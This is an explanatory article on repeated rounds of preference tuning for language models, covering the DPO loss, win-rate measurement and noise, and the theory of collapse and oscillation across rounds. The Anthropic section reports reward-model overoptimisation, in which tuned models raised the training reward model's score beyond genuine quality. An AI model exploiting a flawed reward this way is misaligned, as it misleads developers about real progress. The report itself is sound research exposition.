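# Repeated preference tuning of language models: when further rounds help and why gains stop

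## What a preference-tuning round is and how its gain is measured

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training shifts the model's probabilities toward the better answer and away from the worse one. Developers use it late, once a model has most of its knowledge and skills, mainly to make its answers more helpful and better presented. They can do this once or in repeated cycles. In each new cycle, the updated model writes new answers, someone compares them, and training starts again. Each cycle is called a round, or an "iteration" in many papers. Some models keep improving for several rounds, while others hardly improve after the first.

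### From pretraining to preference tuning

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares how a base model and a further-trained model respond to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

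That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning comes next. It works on whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid, which imitation lacks. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, then optimise the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Many recent pipelines add a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

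For *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage, so readers can see what each stage contributed. At the 405B size, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test described below, from 30.4 to 49.8. It also lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4 to 59.9, before the final stage raised it to 67.3. A gain from preference tuning is therefore always a gain on a particular measure, and the headroom (the improvement still available) can differ between measures.

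An instruct model is one that a developer has already tuned to follow instructions, often partly through preference tuning. Lambert, for example, lists Llama 3 Instruct among the models trained with DPO. Researchers who start from an instruct model call their first cycle round one, but the model may well have been trained on preference data before, possibly several times. A model's training history is everything that came before the round in question, starting with pretraining.

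### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the quantity that training drives down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\,(s_w - s_l)$$

with one shift for each answer:

$$s_w = \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x), \qquad s_l = \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)$$

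Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of these triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy normally made just before training begins. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks.

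The shift $s_w$ is the signed change that training has made to the chosen answer's log-probability, relative to the reference model, and $s_l$ is the same change for the rejected answer. The loss for a single pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z = \beta(s_w - s_l)$, so the loss shrinks as $z$ grows.

In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The log-probabilities are large and negative because each is a sum over the answer's tokens.

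| State of the model | Log-prob. of chosen | Log-prob. of rejected | $z$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first update | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | −37 | −45 | 0.1 × (3 + 7) = 1 | 0.313 |
| After training, outcome B | −42 | −50 | 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1 | 0.313 |

Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is log 2 for every pair, however good or bad the answers. In outcome A, the chosen answer has become more likely and the rejected one much less likely, as one would expect of the method. In outcome B, both have become less likely, but the loss is the same as in A because it depends only on the difference between the two shifts. Lambert describes outcome B as common in practice. The probability lost by both answers must go to other answers, which may not appear anywhere in the training data. Lambert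 lists this as one possible reason why methods that keep sampling new answers can do better than DPO on a fixed set.

The gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, weights each pair by $\sigma(-z)$. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.27 in outcomes A and B. As the margin by which the model correctly orders a pair grows, that pair affects the update less.

The strength parameter $\beta$ multiplies a penalty for departing from the reference model in the RLHF objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss. In the DPO loss itself, $\beta$ scales $z$. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the shifts in outcome A already give $z = 5$ and a loss of 0.007. Almost no gradient remains, so the model settles closer to the reference. A small $\beta$ lets it move further.

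### One round, step by step

Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO as a single round in which the reference model generates two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and training minimises the DPO loss. They add that practitioners would often rather reuse public preference data than collect their own.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, ran the cycle three times in a row on two small instruct models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1. They used Direct Nash Optimization, which has its own theory but in practice is DPO in rounds. One round goes as follows.

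1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, contributes a sixth.
2. GPT-4o then acts as annotator. It reads all six side by side and scores each from 0 to 6 against a written rubric. The researchers throw out replies with missing or unreadable scores.
3. Every answer with a score of five or more becomes a chosen answer, and each answer to the same prompt that scores at least two points lower becomes a rejected partner for it. One point is enough when the current model's answer beats GPT-4o's, since GPT-4o tends to rate its own text highly.
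4. The model trains for one pass over these pairs with the DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the model from the start of the round as reference. The outcome is the starting point of the next round.

Three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors.

The five answers in step 1 are on-policy data because they come from the model in training. The sixth is off-policy. On-policy answers are useful because training then corrects what the model actually writes. The distinction is a matter of degree, since the model changes during step 4 while the answers stay the same. Pipelines also differ in how much on-policy data they use. For the prompts they reused from SFT, Lambert and colleagues combined 19,444 pairs containing an on-policy answer with 96,911 that had none. According to Lambert, two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on chosen answers from a large Qwen model and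 rejected answers from a very small one. Repeating this kind of preference tuning would not count as a second round in the sense used here, because the updated model would contribute nothing to the new data.

Four things may change between one round and the next, and studies often change several at once.

The prompts may be new. Tsai and colleagues split the 63,967 prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into three parts and used one part per round. Their later rounds therefore combine fresh answers with fresh prompts, and the two could contribute separately. Lambert and colleagues have evidence that prompts matter: scores rose as they added pairs with new prompts, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs over the same prompts left the average about where it was. (Those extra pairs recombined old answers. Fresh answers to old prompts might do better.)

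The annotator may also change, for instance to a stronger model or a newly trained reward model. Even if the annotator stays the same, its scores can drift. Over the three Llama rounds of Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o's average score for its own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26, although it had written those answers in advance. The later prompts may have been harder, or GPT-4o's answers may have looked worse beside better competing answers, but the data do not show which.

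Methods also differ in whether they update the reference model between rounds. Tsai and colleagues reset it every round, so the penalty applies only to movement since the previous round, and the total distance from the original model can keep growing. Other methods keep the first reference model throughout, so the penalty in every round applies to movement from the same starting point.

Finally, developers must choose the starting checkpoint. They usually continue from the last round's model, but they could also go back to the original and train it on all the pairs collected so far. A third option is to continue from the last round's model while replaying some old data. Tsai and colleagues mixed in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before, with their old labels.

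In a new round, the answers come from the updated model, so the pairs can target its current faults, including those the previous round introduced. If the reference is reset, $z$ also goes back to zero for every pair. A second epoch, by contrast, is another pass over the old pairs. The answers and labels stay the same, and the weight $\sigma(-z)$ has shrunk on pairs that the model already separates well. The two are easy to confuse in results tables. For example, Tsai and colleagues list "Iter. 3" for one method and "Epoch 3" for another in the same column.

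### Win rates and pass@1

Most studies of chat quality report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test with 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction, and a third model, the judge, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

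Judges like long answers, and the raw win rate is easy to push around as a result. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, took the baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, and merely told it to be concise or to be detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

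$$\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta\text{len}/\text{sd}\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The first term measures model $m$'s quality relative to baseline $b$. The second depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation and passed through tanh so that each extra paragraph counts for less. The third accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In the same experiment, this win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers,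 from 0.94 to 0.98.

This correction matters a great deal for repeated rounds, since answers tend to grow with each one. In Tsai and colleagues' main Mistral run, the average answer grew from 1,375 characters before training to 7,506 after the third round. They say they had not checked whether the regression still works for answers that long.

Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, because the judge and baseline can vary. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model family of that name, uses GPT-4.1 as judge instead of the original GPT-4 Turbo. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o and also replaced the baseline. The effect of further rounds can be judged only from score differences within one study, under one set-up.

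For mathematics and code the common measure is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves at the first attempt. A test suite or a known answer decides, and no judge is involved. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) set the usual procedure for the general case, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. Drawing just $k$ attempts gives unstable results, so the procedure draws a larger number $n$ (200 in that paper), counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes the expected result. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation, writes it out:

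$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For $k=1$ the bracket reduces to $c/n$, so a problem with 50 correct attempts out of 200 counts as a quarter solved.

Automatic checking can also mislead, because a round of tuning that taught only the answer format could look like a large improvement in reasoning. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested a 3B Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before any further training, the model scored 62.9% when the right number counted in any form, but 10.69% when it had to be in the prescribed format.

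### What counts as a plateau

A model has plateaued when the gain from another round is no larger than the measurement noise. Identifying a plateau therefore requires an accurate estimate of the noise, which has at least three sources.

One is the finite number of prompts. For a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts the standard error is about 1.8 points, and Tsai and colleagues report 1.76 for their final Llama model. The difference between two rounds has a larger error, about 2.5 points if the two evaluations are independent, so a gain must reach roughly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A paired analysis on the shared prompts would probably narrow this, but they did not run one. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) gives standard errors of 1 to 2% for its own evaluations, AlpacaEval 2.0 among them. (AlpacaEval also prints a much smaller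 error for the length-controlled rate, at most 0.26 in the runs of Tsai and colleagues. It describes the fit of the regression and says nothing about sampling. Anyone who took it for the noise would find a significant gain nearly everywhere.)

Randomness in the model's answers also makes scores vary. Lambert reproduces figures from the Olmo 3 project in which the same finished model's AlpacaEval scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points across repeated runs.

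The third is training itself, since the same recipe with a different random seed gives a different model. Li found a standard deviation of 0.61 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, across three DPO runs of a 1.5B model, and 2.01 points across two runs of a 3B model. Two runs are too few to estimate a spread reliably, and both figures come from a single round of tuning. Li also discovered that a software fault had stopped the seed from having any effect in many of the original runs, which made training look perfectly repeatable. Li suspects that other studies have the same fault.

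Hardly any of this noise is visible when a study trains each round once. In the main Llama run of Tsai and colleagues, the raw win rate against GPT-4o rose from 35.5% before training to 43.0%, 44.7% and 48.3% over three rounds. The run looks like steady progress, and the study's other win rates rise along with it, but only the first gain clears the 5-point bar. The second and third are 1.6 and 3.6 points. It is just as easy to mistake a real gain for a plateau. If a round truly added 3 points, a single comparison with an error of 2.5 points would miss the bar more than three times in four.

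The first round's measured gain may also be inflated relative to later ones. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates in round one, which gave win rates 5 to 10 points apart, and used the better one in the remaining rounds. They don't say whether they chose it using the reported benchmark. If they did, the first gain includes some luck that the later gains do not.

Relying on one judge adds a problem that more runs would not fix. In the main runs of this study, GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, labelled the pairs, served as one of the opponents and judged the result. A rising score may therefore partly reflect the model becoming more like GPT-4o. If the score stays flat, the model may have stopped improving, or it may be improving in ways this judge does not reward. Changing only the opponent also changed whether Mistral appeared to improve. From round two to round three, its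 length-controlled win rate rose from 13.6% to 18.4% against GPT-4o but slipped from 38.7% to 38.2% against the older GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues conclude that single runs are not enough to distinguish saturation from noise here. Several seeds per round and a judge unrelated to the annotator would help a lot, but both cost money and few studies have them.

### The puzzle

Even with a generous allowance for noise, the same procedure seems to improve some models for only one round and others for several. In the run just described, Llama's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose in every round, from 31.7% to 39.0%, 41.6% and 45.3%. When Mistral Large, a bigger model from the same company, did the labelling for Mistral 7B, the win rate rose from 6.8% to 16.4% in the first round but did not improve on that in the next two, at 14.3% and 16.3%. Training history may explain part of the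 difference, since a model already trained on a lot of preference data may have less left to learn from more of it. It cannot explain all of it, because the same Mistral model improved in all three rounds when GPT-4o did the labelling. Most of the evidence about training history is also indirect, because researchers usually compare models that differ in size, pretraining data and many other ways.

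## What a further round can add in theory

The same three rounds of preference tuning can affect two models very differently, even if the models differ only in how often they already give good answers. This follows from the formula for an ideal round, in which training reaches the exact optimum of its objective. Real rounds fall short of that optimum, and later parts of this section explain how that changes the results.

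### The ideal result of one round

Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, a number that is higher for better answers. For each prompt, an RLHF round looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

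The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part, so the objective trades reward against distance from the reference. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. If we put this into the objective, it becomes

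$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. An ideal round therefore multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer with probability zero keeps probability zero, however high its reward.

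DPO trains on preferences instead of rewards, but it can have the same optimum, $\pi^*$. This holds if it has unlimited pairs that include every possible answer, and if preferences follow the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that DPO's optimum is independent of how often each answer appears in the pairs only if preferences fit this model exactly. They think real preferences almost never do. The formula for $\pi^*$ is therefore a baseline for DPO, and actual results will probably differ from it.

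### A second round, with and without a reset

Suppose the reward, $\beta$ and the reference all stay the same in round two. The objective is then the same function as before, with the same maximum, and the starting checkpoint makes no difference to where that maximum lies. An exact second round changes nothing. (An inexact first round may leave something for the second to finish, so this is no proof that a fixed reference makes repetition useless in practice.)

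Resetting the reference to the latest model changes the result. After one round the model is proportional to $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original. The second round multiplies that by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, and after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, point out that a single round from the original model with $\beta$ divided by $K$ also gives this result. In theory, then, three rounds at a given $\beta$ produce the same model as one round at $\beta/3$. For DPO with resets, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) contains a matching proof that, under Bradley–Terry preferences, each exact round brings the model closer to the optimal one.

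Errors accumulate in the same exponent. If an annotator overrates some kind of answer by $e$ in every round, the exponent after $K$ rounds is $K(r+e)/\beta$, so the bias grows as fast as the signal. Errors that vary at random between rounds would partly cancel. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that in practice, when a model shaped by noisy preferences becomes the next reference, its errors carry over into the next objective and may grow.

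### Why the gain depends on the spread of rewards

To see how much reward each round adds, replace $K/\beta$ with a continuous quantity $a$ and consider the path $\pi_a \propto \pi_0 e^{ar}$. One ideal round moves the model a distance $1/\beta$ along it. Differentiating a single probability gives

$$\frac{d\pi_a(y)}{da} = \pi_a(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r]\big),$$

so answers with above-average reward become more likely and the others less. Multiplying by $r(y)$ and summing over all answers gives the rate at which expected reward rises:

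$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r]}{da} = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi_a(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r]\big) = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_a}(r).$$

The rate equals the variance of reward among the current model's answers to the prompt. If these answers all get about the same reward, there is little to gain, whether they are good or bad.

With one good answer (reward 1) and one bad answer (reward 0), the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the good answer. The variance peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and is below 0.01 when $p$ is 1% or 99%. Each round multiplies the odds $p/(1-p)$ by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.72 when $\beta=1$. The table shows three models that differ only in their starting $p$.

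| Good answers at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 16.9% | 35.5% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 45.1% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 94.3% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The model that starts at 10% improves faster each round, gaining 13, 22 and then 24 points, while the model that starts at 80% gains 12, 5 and then 2. An evaluation that could only detect gains of 5 points or more would probably show the second model levelling off after its second round. The two first-round gains are almost the same, so nobody could tell from them alone which model would keep improving. The model that starts at 1% improves little in its first two rounds and then much faster.

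All three models are on the same curve. A model that starts at 10% passes 80% after about 3.6 rounds, and from then on its gains match those of the model in the bottom row. This is the simplest form of the training-history explanation. If a developer has already tuned an instruct model towards a similar reward, what a researcher calls round one may be round four or five on the curve. The explanation applies only if the two rewards are similar, because earlier tuning for mathematics would not necessarily have used up the gains available from tuning for chat.

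A model's position on the curve cannot be inferred from its benchmark average, because what matters is the variance within each prompt. Suppose two models both give good answers half the time. The first has a 50% chance of answering well on every prompt, and one round at $\beta=1$ raises that to 73%. The second always answers well on half of the prompts and never on the other half. It stays at 50% however many rounds are run, because its variance is zero on every prompt.

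It is also not possible to tell from $\beta$ how far one real round moves a model. At $\beta=0.1$, the setting Tsai and colleagues used in the runs described earlier, an ideal round would raise the two-answer model's share of good answers from 10% to 99.96%, leaving almost nothing for a second round to add. Their Llama model's win rate rose 7.5 points in the first round and kept rising in later rounds. Win rates and shares of good answers are different scales, but one pass over about 21,000 prompts probably stops well short of the optimum.

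### Why not take one large step?

If one bold round can reach the same optimum as several cautious ones, repeating rounds needs another justification. Two theoretical papers each give one, the first based on sampling and the second on optimisation.

Apart from what a model learns from other prompts, training on a stored set of answers can make a good answer more likely only if the set contains one. Shu and colleagues show that extra epochs cannot make up for missing good answers, whereas sampling from an improved model makes them more likely to appear. Suppose the budget is 15 answers per prompt and the original model has a 10% chance of giving a good answer. If all 15 come from that model, the chance of getting at least one good answer is 79%. If five come from the original model, five from the model after round one and five from the model after round two, the chance is 99%.

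The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of repetition because it assumes that the first two rounds were exact. In the first round, five samples contain a good answer only 41% of the time, so on many prompts the model would have to improve through what it learned on others. Shu and colleagues treat such shortfalls as drift from the ideal path, and enough drift cancels the advantage. They also report that, in experiments with Qwen models, training on a single batch levelled off and fresh sampling helped. These were single runs, and the logs don't directly measure how well the samples covered good answers on each prompt.

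Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the optimisation argument in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that shifts probability towards sampled answers in proportion to their reward. They construct a case with one prompt and a base model that produces a best answer at least once in six tries on average. Training raises average reward at every step, but the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and average reward stays almost flat for a long time, well below what the best answer would earn.

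A KL penalty tied to the original model does not prevent this. It has to be weak, or the model could never get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty lets the best answer slip away first. Resets allow a strong penalty in each round, because the permitted small steps add up. With exact rounds and resets, Huang and colleagues bound the remaining gap to the best possible reward after $t$ rounds by

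$$\frac{\beta\,\log C}{t},$$

where $C$ is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the base model's probability of giving a best answer. For the two-answer model that starts at 10%, $C$ is 10 and the bound after three rounds is 0.77. The actual gap is 0.31, so the bound is loose, but it does show that a poor start costs only logarithmically many extra rounds.

If each round ends close enough to its own optimum, the guarantee holds for inexact rounds with $2C$ in place of $C$ in the bound. But for three rounds with $C=10$, the KL divergence from the exact result must stay below about 0.00008 in each round, which would be very hard to verify for a real language model. The stalling result is also a worst case, and it concerns REINFORCE rather than DPO. With DPO too, though, a flat score can leave plenty of room for improvement.

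### When repetition collapses or oscillates

So far a fixed reward has ranked the answers. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption and let any pattern of pairwise preferences stand, including patterns that no ranking can express. They mainly analyse Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum has an explicit formula. For one prompt with a finite list of candidate answers, the model in round $t+1$ satisfies

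$$\log\pi_{t+1}(i) = \alpha\log\pi_t(i) + (1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(i) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,w_t(i) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $w_t(i)$ is the probability that answer $i$ beats an answer drawn at random from the pool used in round $t$. A share $\lambda$ of the pool comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The number $\alpha$ sets the reference, which stays fixed when $\alpha = 0$, resets fully to the latest model when $\alpha = 1$, and is a blend in between. (The original paper's $\beta$ is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.) The analysis assumes exact updates and perfectly known preferences, and its results describe long-run behavior.

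Suppose the answers can be ranked, and preferences get no weaker as two answers lie further apart in the ranking. With full resets, the probability of the top answer then tends to 1, so the model collapses to a single answer. A blended reference prevents total collapse, but the model can still come very close to it if $\lambda/\beta$ is large compared with $1-\alpha$. A more diverse reference model does not remove this tendency.

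A model that follows the ideal path of the previous subsections to its end collapses. In the two-answer table, this means approaching 100% good answers, which is fine. Collapse becomes a fault when several answers are worth keeping, as with most requests for advice or fiction, or when the annotator's favourite is not what people want.

How soon it matters depends on the step size. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, annotators prefer the first 73% of the time, and the reference is fully reset each round. At $\beta=1$, the first answer has a probability of 67% after three rounds and takes 20 rounds to reach 99%. At $\beta=0.1$, its probability is 91% after one round, 99% after two and 99.9% after three.

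In this two-answer case, a blended reference is enough to cause a plateau. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the first round produces half of the model's eventual shift in log-odds, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. Two laboratories could run nominally the same procedure on the same model and see different numbers of useful rounds because they handled the reference differently.

*Oscillation.* Preferences can also run in a circle, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Different annotators might care about different qualities, for example. If each wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$, the even mixture of the three is a resting point, but an unstable one whenever

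$$\alpha^2 + \frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

With a full reset, any use of on-policy answers meets this condition. A model that starts slightly off the even mixture will then circle around it without converging. Stronger anchoring to a fixed reference, less on-policy data and a larger $\beta$ all help the process converge, and Chen and colleagues prove that with enough of them it does so for every pattern of preferences.

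Whether a study of a few rounds would show this cycling depends on the length of a cycle, which can be calculated from the update rule near the even mixture. With $m=0.2$, full resets and only on-policy answers, a cycle at $\beta=1$ takes about 55 rounds, so a three-round study would show nothing unusual. At $\beta=0.1$, a cycle takes about seven rounds and the swings grow by half each round. An answer could then gain probability in round one and lose it again by round three, which might look like overtraining on a chart of win rates.

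Real preferences may not be circular often enough for this to dominate. Chen and colleagues built preference patterns from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, by taking four answers per prompt and comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality such as helpfulness. They kept 118 circular patterns and 4,924 strongly ordered ones, although comparing different pairs on different qualities makes circular patterns more likely. They ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds. With a fuller reset or larger steps, circular patterns swung more and ordered ones collapsed further. This confirms the mathematics on realistic inputs, but the simulations did not train a language model. They find the same qualitative behaviour for DPO, with weaker proofs.

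A separate analysis also favours keeping some anchor, in this case fixed reference data. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, study models retrained each round on those of their own outputs that people select. Without reference data, the process converges, but a small change in people's rewards can lead to a very different end point. Mixing in enough reference data makes the end point unique and stable. The proof requires more than half of the training mix to be reference data when people choose between two outputs at a time.

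### Does the initial model's influence fade?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about repetition. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, they conclude that the influence of a poor initial model should decay exponentially with the number of rounds. They consider training without an outside annotator. In round $t$, the model generates $n$ pairs of answers, and each answer's reward is the log-probability the model assigns to it. The reference model resets every round.

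Their measure of the initial model is $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A model that spreads its probability thinly has a high $\kappa_0$. For a single round they prove that some problems defeat every algorithm of this kind: up to logarithmic factors, the chance that the trained model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. For $T$ rounds they prove an upper bound on the share of prompts where the top answer still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less:

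$$\Pr\big[\text{top answer}\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{S+F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad S = c^{-1/2}, \qquad F_T = q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\kappa_0}, \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

The sign $\lesssim$ means that constants and logarithmic factors are omitted. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. Both must be above zero. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the exact optimum of each round and that $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Only $F_T$ contains $\kappa_0$, and $F_T$ shrinks by the factor $q$ every round. Fu and colleagues interpret this as the familiar pattern of large early gains followed by a plateau.

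The definitions make this result weaker than it looks. Since $c$ is a minimum that includes the initial model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term $F_T$ is therefore never larger than $S$, the term that stays, even after one round. With $c$ held fixed, further rounds can at most halve the bound. For example, with $n=10{,}000$, $c=0.01$ and the worst possible $\kappa_0$ of 100, $S+F_T$ is 20 after one round, 13 after two and 10.9 after three, with a floor of 10. The floor also depends on the initial model, because an unconfident initial model lowers $c$.

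A second limit is that the theorem concerns confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. With a log-probability reward and $\beta=1$, an exact round squares every probability and rescales. If a model gives one answer 60% and the other 40%, the first answer's probability rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct. The order of the answers never changes, so these rounds make the model more confident in its initial choice but cannot correct it. Practical self-rewarding systems often have the model grade its answers in words, which allows a grade to contradict the model's initial preference.

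### Over three rounds

The collapse result and the fading result mostly describe the same event, in which the top answer ends up with nearly all the probability. Chen and colleagues treat this as a collapse and warn about repetition, while Fu and colleagues treat it as a success and recommend repetition. The fading theorem also requires a small $\beta$, which means large steps, and with large steps the probability concentrates in a round or two. The oscillation result doesn't contradict the fading theorem, because oscillation needs circular preferences and a model's own log-probabilities always put its answers in a single order.

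Which answer wins depends on where the preferences come from. If they come from outside the model and follow a clear order, the preferred answer wins as long as the initial model gives it some probability. With pure self-reward, the initial model already determines the winner. The initial model's influence on which answer wins should therefore fade in studies that use an independent annotator, but this cannot be assumed when the model judges itself.

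Even with an outside reward, the gap between models with different starting points can last beyond the usual number of rounds. In the two-answer table, the models that start at 10% and 80% are 70 points apart before training, 68 after one round, 52 after two, and 30 after three, where many experiments stop. The gap takes five rounds to fall to 6 points.

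## Meta's Llama and chat models: rounds with newly collected human preferences

The formulas in the previous section mostly keep the reward fixed while the language model changes, but the first companies to run preference tuning in rounds changed the reward as well. In each round, people compared answers from the newest models, and the developers retrained the reward model on those comparisons before tuning the language model again. Another round can help even where repeating the same training would not, because it adds new information about what people prefer.

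### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the practice in 2022, but *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that Stiennon and colleagues had already retrained a reward model on new outputs in 2020.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then tuned a language model against the first reward model and scored it with the second. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first was higher. From then on, part of the apparent progress came from errors in the first reward model. They wanted to fix this problem, and suspected that the reward models had seen too few very good answers and so were least reliable on the better answers that training was moving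 toward.

To fix this, they had crowdworkers chat with the best current model and compare its answers. They mixed these comparisons with the old ones, trained a new reward model, and used it to train a new language model. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. Each language model started from the same 52-billion-parameter model, not from the previous week's. Restarting with the same reward model and settings would have repeated the earlier run, so any improvement had to come from the new comparisons. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, they gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

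The helpfulness data included 44,000 comparisons from the initial model and 52,000 from the same model with a filter, in which an early reward model picked the best of (usually) 16 answers. The weekly models added 22,000. The final reward model, trained on all three parts, matched the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the first part, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Better answers were evidently harder to tell apart, although the smaller number of training pairs in the third part may also have lowered agreement there. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further tuning once a model's scores were high, which fits the earlier result that gains shrink as the spread of rewards narrows.

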